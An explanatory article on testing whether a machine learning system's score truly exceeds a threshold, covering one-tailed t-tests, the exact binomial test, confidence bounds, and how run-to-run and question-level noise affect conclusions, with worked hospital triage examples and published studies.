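# Testing Whether a Learning System Exceeds a Performance Threshold: T-Tests, Few Runs and Multiple Comparisons

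## What does it mean to say that a system exceeds a threshold?

To test whether a learning system exceeds a performance threshold, researchers run it several times and average its scores. They then use a statistical hypothesis test to judge whether the scores support the claim that the system's true average lies above the threshold. A learning system here means any program that gets its behaviour from data, such as an image classifier, a language model or a software agent built on one. The threshold may be chance performance, a result from an earlier paper, the performance of people on the same task, or a number set by a regulator or customer. The usual test is the one-tailed t-test, and researchers often apply it to many scores at once after only a few runs.

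Suppose a program sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine. A hospital will buy it only if its accuracy, the share of messages it sorts correctly, is above 0.80. The developers evaluate it five times and get 0.82, 0.79, 0.83, 0.81 and 0.80. The average is 0.81, but that doesn't settle whether the program exceeds 0.80.

A *run* is one execution of the training or evaluation procedure, with its own random choices, that yields one score per metric. A *metric* is a rule that turns the program's outputs into a number, such as accuracy or the share of urgent messages that the program catches. A *configuration* is one setting of everything the developers can choose, including the model, prompt, tools, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. All five runs above use the same configuration. If the developers reword the prompt, the next five scores belong to a different configuration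 and estimate a different quantity. The *threshold* in this example is 0.80.

A system's score varies between runs even when its configuration stays the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, solved 23.9% of the tasks on average, but its scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Across all the configurations they tried, the gap between the best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Some of this variation comes from sampling, the random choice among likely next words, but with sampling switched off, the same agent's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

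So there are two averages to keep apart. The *true average* is the mean score that the configuration would reach over endlessly many runs, and nobody observes it. The average of the runs at hand, 0.81, is an estimate of it, and another five runs would almost surely give another estimate. The hospital cares about the true average, because it will use the program on future messages. (Even "true average" has some slack in it. NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider stock of questions like them, and repeated runs on one fixed set of messages are weak evidence about other messages.)

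### Why a mean above the line is not enough

An average above 0.80 across several runs is not enough to show that the program exceeds the requirement. Suppose the program's true average is exactly 0.80, so that it does not exceed the requirement. If its scores vary symmetrically around 0.80, the average of any number of runs is as likely to be above 0.80 as below it, and a rule that declares success whenever the average is above 0.80 passes this program half the time. More runs don't help, because although the average of fifty runs tends to be closer to 0.80, it is still equally likely to fall on either side.

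Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, proved a version of this result for factories. Buyers of manufactured parts often require a capability index, a measure of how comfortably the parts fit within their tolerances, of at least 1.33, and suppliers estimate it from perhaps 20 to 50 parts. When the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval tends to one half as the sample grows. Elsewhere it is approximately

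Φ(√n × (true value − threshold) / σ),

where n is the sample size, σ is the spread of the estimate before the division by √n, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The same formula fits the hospital's case if σ is the standard deviation of the scores from run to run, about 0.016 in the five scores above. A program with a true average of 0.79 falls short of the 0.80 threshold, yet a single run scores above it about 27% of the time, and the average of five runs does so about 8% of the time. More runs do help here, because the range of true averages for which the two verdicts are almost equally likely narrows as 1/√n. Four times as many runs halve that range, but no number of runs eliminates it.

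### The vocabulary of the test

With a significance test, the developers choose how often a system whose true average accuracy is exactly at the threshold will pass, instead of leaving it at about half the time. The test is designed to reject a *null hypothesis*, which here is the claim that the true average accuracy is 0.80 or lower. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) calls a hypothesis of this form one-sided or dividing. It defends one-sided tests when the practical question is itself one-sided, such as whether a new drug is at least as good as the standard one. The hospital's question is also one-sided.

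The *standard error* is the estimated spread of the sample average. For independent runs, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 0.016 / √5, or about 0.007. The observed average of 0.81 is therefore about 1.4 standard errors above the threshold.

The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least this favourable to the claim if the true average were exactly 0.80. The calculation uses 0.80 because scores this good would be even rarer if the true average were lower, which makes 0.80 the hardest case to rule out. The one-tailed t-test converts the 1.4 standard errors and the number of runs into a p-value of 0.115. If a program with a true average of exactly 0.80 went through the five-run experiment a hundred times, about eleven or twelve of the experiments would give a result this good or better.

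The *significance level*, written alpha, is the p-value below which the developers reject the null hypothesis, usually 0.05. Their p-value of 0.115 is higher, so they cannot reject it. With this spread between runs, they would have needed an average of about 0.815 to do so. Greenland and colleagues stress that researchers fix the significance level in advance, as part of the design, and compute the p-value from the data. The two also have different origins. Ronald Fisher, who popularised p-values in the 1920s, treated them as graded evidence against a hypothesis, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule that would limit mistakes over many repeated decisions. Current practice mixes the two approaches, which causes some of the confusion described below.

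A *false positive* is declaring that the program exceeds 0.80 when it does not. A *false negative* is failing to declare it when it does. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a true excess of a given size, so it can be calculated only for a specified size. The table gives these probabilities for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.016.

| True average | One run scores above 0.80 | Average of five runs is above 0.80 | t-test on five runs declares an excess (alpha = 0.05) |
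|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 27% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.81 | 73% | 92% | 32% |
| 0.82 | 89% | over 99% | 74% |

In the top two rows, every declaration that a program exceeds the threshold is a false positive. The test cuts the false positive rate from 50% to 5% for a program exactly at the threshold, but it also produces more false negatives, as the bottom two rows show. A program with a true average of 0.81 should pass, but the test misses it 68% of the time. A hospital that asks for strong evidence from five runs will reject many adequate programs.

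### Where thresholds come from

The lowest common threshold is chance. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of whether language models can discover multi-step plans, tests the null hypothesis that the model guesses among k branches and so succeeds with probability 1/k. It uses the binomial distribution, instead of a t-test, to calculate how often guessing would get at least as many answers right. With four branches and 100 questions, guessing gets 25 right on average, and a model needs at least 33 to exceed chance at the 5% level.

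A second kind of threshold is a published baseline, an earlier system's score on the same benchmark. Authors tend to treat it as exact, although it too came from a limited number of runs, often one. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported gain of two or three points over a predecessor may be due only to a lucky run. Human scores are also estimates. If nurses sorted the same messages with an accuracy of 0.80, that figure would depend on which nurses took part.

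Other thresholds come from contracts and safety rules. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, described two types of numerical target in its 2013 guidance on device trials. An objective performance criterion is a pass/fail number that experts derive from historical data across many studies. A performance goal is based on less data, and the FDA considers it weaker evidence. The agency generally advises against goals that come from the manufacturer and notes that both types of target become outdated as the technology improves.

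*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* uses such targets. The system looks for diabetic eye disease. The trial's null hypotheses were that its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags) was below 75% and that its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) was below 77.5%. The investigators tested each hypothesis at a one-sided level of 2.5% and required rejecting both. Their alternative hypotheses were the performance they expected, 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity.

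Readers can easily mistake an expected performance for a threshold. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, a 2026 study of software that triages patients' messages, bases its own requirement of 0.80 for both sensitivity and specificity on that trial, and describes the trial's endpoints as sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. But 85% was the expected sensitivity, and the threshold was 75%. The trial's system had an observed sensitivity of 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that the data do not reject at the 5% level) from 81.8% to 91.2%. That is good evidence of a true sensitivity above 75%, but not of one above 85%, because the interval extends well below 85%. The interval for specificity, 88.3% to 92.7%, lies above both the threshold and the expected value, so the distinction makes no difference there.

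Sometimes the threshold is one person's judgement. In *AusClinBench*, a test of 28 AI models on Australian clinical rules, Epstein (2026) first set the threshold at 90%, then raised it to 95% after seeing results, on the ground that an error rate of one in ten is too high for a rule that decides a subsidy or a vaccine. Moving a threshold after seeing results would normally be a serious problem, because whoever moves it can choose the verdict. Here the verdict was the same at both thresholds, because the best model scored 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, which contains both 90% and 95%. Epstein's rule has a third outcome besides "pass" and "fail" for when the interval contains the threshold, which is that the benchmark cannot settle the matter and needs more questions. A rule with only "pass" and "fail" would have passed the model at 90% and failed it at 95%, on equally weak grounds.

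### What a p-value is not

The American Statistical Association rarely issues statements on statistical practice, but in 2016 it issued one on p-values. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) introduces the statement and reprints its six principles, two of which apply directly to claims that a system exceeds a threshold.

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the true average is exactly 0.80, so it cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true, or that chance alone produced the data. For the hospital's program, p = 0.115 does not mean an 11.5% chance that the program falls short. Finding that chance also requires an estimate of how plausible an excess was before the test. For example, if 80 of 100 programs have a true average of exactly 0.80 and the other 20 have 0.82, and each is tested with five runs as in the table, the test wrongly passes about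 4 of the 80 and rightly passes about 15 of the 20. Roughly one declared success in five is then false. If only 5 of the 100 had a true average of 0.82, more than half of the declared successes would be false, even though the significance level is 5% in both cases.

If every true average was equally plausible before the runs, the misreading gives the right number, because the one-sided p-value then equals the probability that the program falls short. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses a formula of this kind for the risk that a factory process misses its requirement, then weighs that risk against costs. If a wrong approval costs nineteen times as much as a wrong rejection, the buyer should approve only when the risk is at most one in twenty. This is a sensible way to decide, but it needs a probability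 about the process itself, and a p-value gives one only if every true average was equally plausible beforehand.

The other principle is that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or its importance. "Any effect, no matter how tiny, can produce a small p-value" if there are enough data. Suppose a rival program averages 0.802 over 200 runs, with the same spread. Its p-value is about 0.04, so it passes, while the program that averaged 0.81 over five runs fails, even though it exceeds the threshold by five times as much. A hospital cannot tell from either p-value whether an extra 0.002 is worth paying for.

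A high p-value is also easy to misread. Greenland and colleagues point out that failing to reject a hypothesis is not evidence that it is true, because the same data may fit other hypotheses equally well. The five scores average 0.81, so they are exactly as compatible with a true mean of 0.82 as with one of 0.80. Failing to find that the system is significantly above 0.80 therefore doesn't show that its true mean is 0.80 or lower.

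These mistakes are common even among people trained in statistics or research methods. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 surveys with more than 15,000 participants. In one, 80% of methodology instructors accepted at least one of six false statements about a significant result. In another, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions on whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. About a third of 418 Spanish academic psychologists thought that a significant result implies an important effect. The surveys' questions differ too much to give a single overall rate, and some were poor, but the same errors recur across surveys.

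Statisticians have not agreed on a remedy. In a review of the decade since the statement, Matthews (2026) recounts that a 2019 editorial urged researchers to stop using the term "statistical significance", and that a task force of the association replied in 2021 that significance tests remain valuable when properly applied and interpreted. The most widely cited recent proposal, from 2018, keeps the test but lowers the usual significance level from 0.05 to 0.005.

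Nobody in that dispute defends picking out a p-value after the fact. The 0.115 above is based on the assumption that the developers ran the program five times, on one metric, and reported all five scores. If they had tried twenty prompts and shown the hospital only the best one, the calculation would look the same, but the 5% error rate would no longer hold. Under the 2016 statement, researchers should therefore disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed.

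## How does a one-tailed t-test against a threshold work?

A t-test compares the gap between the average score and the threshold with how far an average of that many runs typically is from the true average. Suppose a rival company offers the hospital its own program for sorting messages, and five runs score 0.81, 0.84, 0.79, 0.86 and 0.83. The hospital still requires accuracy above 0.80.

### Building t from five scores

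The five scores average 0.826, which is 0.026 above the threshold. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the scores vary from run to run, which the standard deviation measures. The scores differ from their average by −0.016, 0.014, −0.036, 0.034 and 0.004. The squares of these differences add up to 0.00292. Dividing by four gives 0.00073, whose square root is the standard deviation, s = 0.027.

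The divisor is four, although there are five scores, because the differences from a sample's own average always add up to zero, so any four of them determine the fifth. Statisticians therefore say that a sample of n scores has n − 1 *degrees of freedom*. Dividing by five would give 0.024, but it underestimates the spread on average because scores lie closer to their own average than to the true one.

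High and low runs partly cancel, so an average varies less than a single score. The standard error here is 0.027 / √5 = 0.0121, and the test statistic is

t = (mean − threshold) / (s / √n) = (0.826 − 0.80) / 0.0121 = 2.15.

The observed average is 2.15 standard errors above the threshold. The same formula is also used outside machine learning. PNNL's *One Sample t Test*, a help page from a US national laboratory, takes the procedure from Environmental Protection Agency guidance and calls the threshold an "action level".

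### Why the normal curve gives the wrong answer

The developers need the probability of getting a t of 2.15 or more if the true average is exactly 0.80. If they knew the true standard deviation, they could use the normal distribution, which gives 0.016. But they estimated the standard deviation from the same five scores, and when the estimate is too small, t comes out too large. Large values of t therefore occur more often than under the normal distribution.

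William Gosset, a Guinness brewer who published as "Student", solved this problem in 1908. Many chemical and agricultural experiments were too costly to repeat often, and researchers were using the standard deviation of a tiny sample in the normal formula as if it were exact. In *The Probable Error of a Mean*, Gosset first worked out how the standard deviations of small samples vary when the measurements follow a normal distribution. He then showed that a sample's standard deviation is uncorrelated with the distance between its mean and the true mean. From these two results he derived the distribution of that distance divided by the sample's standard deviation.

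The true standard deviation does not appear in the resulting formula. That is why the test is usable: the developers never need to know the true spread, only the number of runs. Student wrote that beyond a certain point the normal curve "gives a false feeling of security". In his example with ten observations, the normal curve puts the odds at about 7,000 to 1 that the true mean lies below a certain value, and the correct curve puts them at about 550 to 1. (The normal figure seems to be a slip, since a modern calculation gives about 3,400 to 1, but that is still six times too confident.)

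Student's distribution has fatter tails when there are fewer degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom, the probability of a t of 2.15 or more is 0.049, about three times what it would be under a normal distribution. This one-tailed p-value is just below 0.05, so the rival program passes.

The *critical value* is the t that a sample must reach for a p-value of 0.05. For the normal curve it is 1.645. The last column of the table shows how often a system exactly at the threshold would pass if researchers used 1.645 anyway.

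| Runs | Degrees of freedom | Critical value of t | False positive rate with 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.31 | 17.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.92 | 12.1% |
| 5 | 4 | 2.13 | 8.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.83 | 6.7% |
| 30 | 29 | 1.70 | 5.5% |

The t and normal curves differ most for large values of t from very few runs. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a model that flags harmful requests and replies. Its developers trained the smallest version three times, compared the average score with that of an earlier system, and got t = 12.63. On the normal curve, the probability of a value at least that large is below 10⁻³⁵. On the t curve with two degrees of freedom, the one-tailed p-value is 0.003. That is still strong evidence, but three runs are too few to justify the far smaller probability from the normal curve.

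Student also mentioned that an experimenter can avoid this problem after repeating the same kind of experiment many times, because the long series gives a standard deviation accurate enough to use for later, shorter ones. A company with two hundred earlier runs of the same configuration could use their standard deviation to test a few new runs, and the normal curve would then be nearly right.

Because s is in the denominator, a better run can also lower t. If the rival program's best run had scored 0.90 instead of 0.86, its average would rise from 0.826 to 0.834, but s would rise from 0.027 to 0.042 and t would fall to 1.83. The p-value would then be 0.071, so the program would fail the test despite the higher score.

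### The same test as a lower bound

The program passes when t is at least the critical value, which is 2.13 for five runs:

(mean − threshold) / (s / √n) ≥ 2.13.

Multiplying both sides by the standard error and moving the threshold to the right gives

mean − 2.13 × (s / √n) ≥ threshold.

The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Here it is 0.826 − 2.13 × 0.0121 = 0.8002. Because the two inequalities are equivalent, the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level exactly when this bound is at or above the threshold. The 95% describes the method. If the developers repeated the five-run experiment many times and computed a bound each time, about 95% of the bounds would lie below the true average.

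The bound is more informative than the pass/fail verdict. It exceeds 0.80 by only 0.0002, so the program would have failed against a requirement of 0.81. Another hospital that requires 0.78 can use the same bound without running a new test. With only five runs, the result also depends heavily on each score. If the worst run had scored 0.78 instead of 0.79, the program would have failed at 0.80.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) used a rule of this form in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*. They modified Adam, a standard procedure for adjusting a language model's parameters during training, and trained each smaller model three times with each version. With two degrees of freedom, they counted a gain only if it exceeded 2.92 × s / √3. Here s combines the spread of both systems, since both vary, but the rule is otherwise the same. In one setting, accuracy rose from 0.359 to 0.365. This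 gain of 0.006 counted because the runs varied little and it had to exceed only about 0.005. In another, accuracy rose by the same amount, from 0.366 to 0.372, but the gain did not count because the runs varied more and it had to exceed about 0.012.

The usual 95% confidence interval for the rival program runs from 0.792 to 0.860, which includes the threshold of 0.80. It extends lower than the one-sided bound because it leaves out 2.5% on each side, while the one-sided bound leaves out 5% on one side only. The two-sided interval that matches a one-tailed test at 0.05 is the 90% interval, which runs from 0.800 to 0.852. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of what happens when models train against flawed automatic checks, uses 90% intervals by default for this reason. A paper that reports a 95% interval next to a one-tailed p-value uses two different standards of evidence, which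 can disagree near the threshold.

### One tail or two

The null hypothesis of a two-tailed test is that the true average equals exactly 0.80, so scores far below the threshold also count as evidence against it. NIST's *T Test*, the manual page for a statistics program, describes this form first, though the program also runs the one-tailed version. The two-tailed p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a t of 2.15 or more in either direction. Student's distribution is symmetrical, so this probability is 0.098, twice the one-tailed value. The rival program therefore fails the two-tailed test, although it passes the one-tailed test.

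The direction of a one-tailed test has to be fixed before anyone sees the scores. If the true average is exactly 0.80, a team that looks at the scores first and then tests on whichever side of 0.80 their average falls on will find "significance" at the 0.05 level 10% of the time, 5% on each side. Statsig's *One-Sided Test*, a help page from a company that sells software for online experiments, gives the same warning about running a one-sided test in each direction.

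The direction must be fixed early, but sources differ on what else justifies a one-tailed test. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on comparing learning algorithms, allows one when researchers have a prior idea of which algorithm performs better. Statsig has a stricter condition, that the experimenter must be willing to miss a change in the other direction. In its example, a new feature might affect how often an app crashes. A company that needs to know if crashes increase, but would do nothing differently if they decreased, can use the whole 5% significance level to test for an increase.

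Statsig's condition is better. Developers almost always expect their own system to win, so if expectation were enough, nearly every paper could use a one-tailed test. Indifference to results in the other direction is rarer, and a team can check for it by asking what it would have done with an average of 0.74. The hospital would have declined to buy the program, as it would with an average of 0.80. Since a true average well below the requirement leads to the same decision as one exactly at it, a one-tailed test is legitimate. A research team comparing a new training method with a published baseline often needs a two-tailed test, because it might well have reported a clearly worse result as a finding. For that team, a one-tailed test would halve the p-value without justification. The same is true of a team that gets a p-value of 0.098 from a two-tailed test and then decides it only cared about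 improvements.

Some researchers avoid the argument by keeping one tail and halving the significance level. The trial of the eye-disease system tested sensitivity and specificity this way, at a one-sided 2.5%. This requires as much evidence of an excess as a two-tailed test at 5%. With five runs, the critical value rises to 2.78, so the rival program's t-statistic of 2.15 is not enough. *RealGuard* used a two-tailed test even though it claimed that its model beat the earlier one. Its results were still significant, with two-tailed p-values between 0.004 and 0.006 for the three model sizes.

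### A published test with ten runs

*Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis* (Koa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that forecasts share prices over the next ten trading days. The system combines a language model that reasons in words about past prices with a separate forecasting model. The main metric is mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and actual prices (rescaled). Lower is better, so the test runs in the opposite direction. The null hypothesis is that the true average error is at or above the threshold, and a strongly negative t is evidence that it is below.

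The threshold was the error of the second-best system in their comparison, 0.06737. Koa and colleagues ran their own system with ten random seeds (a seed is the number that sets a run's random choices). The errors averaged 0.06661, with a standard deviation of 0.00054. They reported

t = (0.06661 − 0.06737) / (0.00054 / √10) = −4.42,

with a one-tailed p-value of 0.00083. (The rounded figures give −4.45, and the small difference comes from the rounding.) With nine degrees of freedom, t had to be below −1.83. For an error, the matching bound is an upper one, and here it is 0.0669, below the threshold of 0.0674. A second test, on mean absolute error, gave t = −20.04. Doubling the p-values would change neither verdict, so the choice of one tail, which decided the fate of the rival program, makes no practical difference here.

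The result is good evidence that the system's true average error is below 0.06737, if that number is exact. The average improvement is small, about 1.1% of the earlier system's error, but it shows up clearly because the ten runs vary little. Their standard deviation is less than 1% of their average.

After the tests, Koa and colleagues used the best of the ten runs, with an error of 0.06594, in all their later evaluations. Their main table of results gives this run's error, rounded to 0.0659, for this dataset. The p-value of 0.00083 applies instead to the ten-run average of 0.06661, which beats the earlier system by only a little over half as much.

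### Pass/fail scores and the exact binomial test

Often a researcher has only one run, in which the system answers a set of questions and each answer is right or wrong. There is then no standard deviation between runs to estimate. But none is needed, because the threshold itself determines how much the number of right answers would vary. If the system gets each of n questions right with probability c, independently, the probability of k or more right answers is

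P(K ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) cʲ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j questions are right. With c set to the threshold, this sum is the one-tailed p-value. It is exact, with no normal approximation, which is why researchers call the method the *exact binomial test*. The study of multi-step planning described earlier used the same distribution to test for guessing.

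*CamSpokenNLI* (Ebika, 2026) applied the test to two of Cameroon's spoken languages: Cameroon Pidgin English, and Camfranglais, which mixes French, English, Pidgin and local languages. For each of 114 sentence pairs per language, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Each answer is correct for 38 pairs, so chance is 1/3. A system that guesses gets 46 or more right with probability 0.070, and 47 or more with probability 0.047. The lowest passing score at the 0.05 level is therefore 47, or 41.2%, nearly eight points above chance. Since scores are whole numbers, no score gives a p-value of exactly 0.05, and the test's real false positive rate is 4.7%.

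Ebika trained a language model three times on the Pidgin pairs, with different seeds, and it got 52, 53 and 48 right. All three scores pass. Ebika then repeated the training with the first sentence of every pair hidden, which should make the task impossible. The scores were 46, 50 and 47. Two of the three still pass, and a single question separates the 46 that failed from the 47 that passed. (Ebika tested each seed separately, because three runs on the same 114 pairs are not independent evidence.)

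A model that is not given the first sentence cannot be using the relation between the two. It probably relies on the wording of the second sentence. For instance, none of the sentences in the "neither" group contains a negation word, while some in the other two groups do. Rejecting the null hypothesis showed only that the model did better than guessing, not how it did so. Ebika concludes that the wording may account for much of the accuracy, and the model given both sentences did not do significantly better in any of the direct comparisons.

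The exact binomial test has a corresponding lower bound, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the lowest success rate that the test does not reject given the observed count. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a study of how to tell whether an AI agent's changes to itself are real improvements, gives the bound for k successes in m trials as the 5th percentile of the Beta(k, m − k + 1) distribution, which most statistical software can compute. For 47 right out of 114, the bound is 0.3345, just above 1/3, and for 46 it is 0.326, just below, so the bound again agrees with the test.

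The test and the bound agree because they come from the same calculation, and a bound built differently can disagree with the test. In the self-improvement study, a test on pass/fail results can establish that a change improved the agent even when the lower bound on the size of the gain is zero or negative. The study builds that bound by combining two others, which makes it more cautious than the test.

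### What the t-test assumes

The t-test p-values above are correct only if the runs are independent and their averages roughly follow a normal distribution. Independence matters because dividing by √n assumes that each run adds new information. Student knew that successive laboratory experiments tended to resemble each other, so the standard deviation calculated from pairs of them was nearly always too low. Whether the runs of a learning system are independent depends on what changes between them.

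Assuming a normal distribution is safer with many runs than with few, because averages of many scores tend towards one even when the scores themselves are not normal. With five runs, the scores need to be roughly normal, and five are too few to show whether they are. Student accepted the assumption for that reason, and thought that only an extreme departure from it would lead to serious error. He also tried his formulas on real data by writing the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals on pieces of cardboard, shuffling them, and drawing 750 samples of four. The measurements were not perfectly normal, but this made very little difference to the distribution he was testing.

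Learning systems' scores can depart from the bell shape much further than people's heights do. Colas and colleagues warn that an algorithm's scores may cluster around more than one value. Suppose that a training procedure gives a score very close to 0.82 nine times out of ten, but collapses one time in ten and gives 0.62. The true average is exactly 0.80, so the system does not exceed the threshold. Yet five runs will include no collapse 59% of the time, and then the average is about 0.82, the standard deviation is tiny, and t is huge. Student's derivation relied on a sample's average and standard deviation being unrelated, but here the samples with the highest averages also have the smallest spread. As a result, the test passes this system about 59% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

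## What do the runs sample, and is the threshold exact?

A t-test treats the runs as a random sample, so its conclusion covers only what varied between them. Anything the developers keep the same in every run has no effect on the spread of the scores, so the test doesn't account for it. The threshold is also uncertain if it is another system's measured score, because a second measurement would probably have given a different number.

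### What can vary

A system's score depends on at least six things that could have been different. The table shows what you can conclude from a significant result if only one of them varies between runs.

| What varies | What a significant result supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The training procedure, on this data, gives models that average above the threshold on these test items | Other training data, other test items |
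| Data split | The procedure exceeds the threshold on this dataset, however one divides it | Another dataset from the same source |
| Test items | This trained system exceeds the threshold on items of this kind | Whether retraining would give an equally good system |
| Sampling of answers | This system exceeds the threshold on these exact items | New items, retrained systems |
| Prompt | The model exceeds the threshold on average over prompts like these | Everything that stayed fixed |
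| Judge (the person or model that grades the answers) | The result does not depend on one judge | Errors that all the judges share |

Developers often vary only the training seed and keep one fixed data split, which may leave out the largest source of variation in scores. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) trained systems for five tasks, including image classification and judging the sentiment of sentences. They varied one source of variation at a time, 200 times each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. New starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as a new order of training examples. Repeating the automatic search for hyperparameters added, on average, as much variance as new starting weights. The models were small by current standards, so the proportions may not carry over to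 large language models.

The claim determines which sources should vary. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) distinguishes testing a trained predictor from testing a learning algorithm. The hospital is buying a trained predictor, so it needs evidence about performance on new messages and can ignore how the program would have turned out with another seed. A research team that claims to have a better training method is testing the algorithm, so it has to retrain, ideally on different data.

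Prompts and judges are easy to overlook because developers usually choose one of each and keep it. Five runs with one prompt don't support the claim that "the model" exceeds the threshold, since another reasonable wording might score lower. A judge that wrongly accepts two answers in every hundred adds about two points to every run, so the average is too high even though the standard deviation stays small.

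### Running the same messages again

The program's five scores in the hospital example could all come from the same 100 messages. Suppose another program, on the same 100 messages, always sorts 80 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and sorts each of the other 10 correctly half the time. Its true average on these messages is 0.85, and the standard deviation of its scores between runs is 0.016. If its five runs also average 0.85, it has given 425 correct answers out of 500. The developers can test this result against 0.80 in three ways.

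| Unit of analysis | Calculation | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 500 answers | Exact binomial test on 425 out of 500 | 0.002 |
| 5 runs | t-test on the five scores | 0.001 |
| 100 messages | t-test on each message's average over the five runs | 0.065 |

The first calculation is wrong for any claim about new messages. It treats 500 answers as independent, although the program saw only 100 messages and gave the same result every time on 90 of them. With twenty runs, there would be 1,700 correct answers out of 2,000 and the same method would give a p-value below one in a hundred million, but the developers would have learned almost nothing more about how the program handles other messages.

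*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes this error in tests of whether a cheaper version of a language model is worse than the original. In the extreme case where every rerun gives identical results, reruns add no evidence. Yet if the cheaper version gets more questions newly wrong than newly right, adding reruns can make the p-value arbitrarily small.

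In one of their own comparisons, a compressed version of the model Llama 3.3 70B got 346 questions wrong that the original got right, and 306 right that the original got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, these two outcomes would be equally likely. Testing that hypothesis gives a p-value of 0.063. Counting an identical second run as new data would double both counts and reduce the p-value to 0.014. Counting ten identical runs would reduce it to about 0.0000004.

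Reruns often give nearly identical results. Kübler and colleagues evaluated Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command and random sampling switched off. On four of the six benchmarks, none of the 19,741 scores changed. On the other two, hardware rounding errors changed a few hundred scores, nearly all on one set of mathematics problems.

Repeated runs are still useful when the answers vary between runs. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, ran a 2025 mathematics competition with 30 problems ten times for each model, which averages out much of the luck in each answer. The sample remains 30 problems, not 300. Kübler and colleagues recommend averaging each question's scores over the runs and then testing across questions, as in the last row of the table.

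The t-test on five runs gives an even smaller p-value than the binomial test, but it is valid only for a narrower claim. Because the runs vary little around 0.85, it is good evidence that the program's true average on these 100 messages exceeds 0.80. That claim isn't useful to the hospital, which already knows the right answers to these messages.

### Separating the two kinds of noise

The reason that more runs help so little in this example is that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of messages. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates *data noise*, which comes from testing on one set of questions instead of another, from *prediction noise*, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. The two variances add up:

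total variance = variance of the questions' true averages + average variance of the answers to one question.

For the program above, the first part is 0.1025 and the second is 0.025. With N questions and K answers to each, the standard error of the average score is

√(data variance / N + prediction variance / (N × K)).

With 100 messages, this gives a standard error of 0.036 for one run, 0.033 for five and 0.032 for very many. Extra runs reduce only the second term. The t-test on five runs uses a standard error of 0.007, because the data noise is the same in every run and so doesn't add to the variation between them.

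Wang measured both kinds of noise in more than a hundred thousand comparisons between pairs of models, and usually found more prediction noise than data noise. On 500 mathematics questions, the standard error from the data was typically less than half the standard error from the predictions. The result differs from the hospital example because Wang compared models that had answered the same questions. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the data noise cancels when one subtracts their scores. It doesn't cancel when one compares a model with a fixed threshold.

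Combining both techniques can greatly reduce the difference needed for significance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points if the analysis ignores that they were tested on the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

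The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, shifts noise between data noise and prediction noise. On a code reasoning benchmark, Wang found mostly data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and mostly prediction noise at 0.8, with about the same total. Lowering the temperature will therefore make runs agree more closely and raise run-level t-statistics, but it won't make developers any more certain about new questions.

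Results for single questions also give a better estimate of the prediction noise. The usual method takes the variance of the K overall scores, so with five runs it uses only five numbers. The alternative takes the variance of the five answers to each question and averages it over all questions. In Wang's example of 100 questions and five runs, the usual estimate is about 500 times more variable. The alternative is valid only if the randomness affects each question separately. This is true of sampled answers but not of training seeds, because a bad seed can lower the score on every question at once.

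Data noise, the chance variation from choosing the test items, doesn't matter when the aim is to solve those specific items. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a list of important open problems. In such cases, developers need to consider only the variation between runs.

### Groups of related items

Messages can also be related to each other, for example when one patient wrote several of them. If answers come in groups of m, and two answers in the same group have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth about

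n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Repeated runs are a special case in which each message is a group. In the hospital example, the correlation between two answers to the same message is the data variance divided by the total, 0.1025 / 0.1275 = 0.80. The 500 answers are therefore worth 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.80), or about 119 independent ones. If the 100 messages came from 20 patients who wrote five each, with a correlation of 0.3, even a single run would contain only about 45 independent answers.

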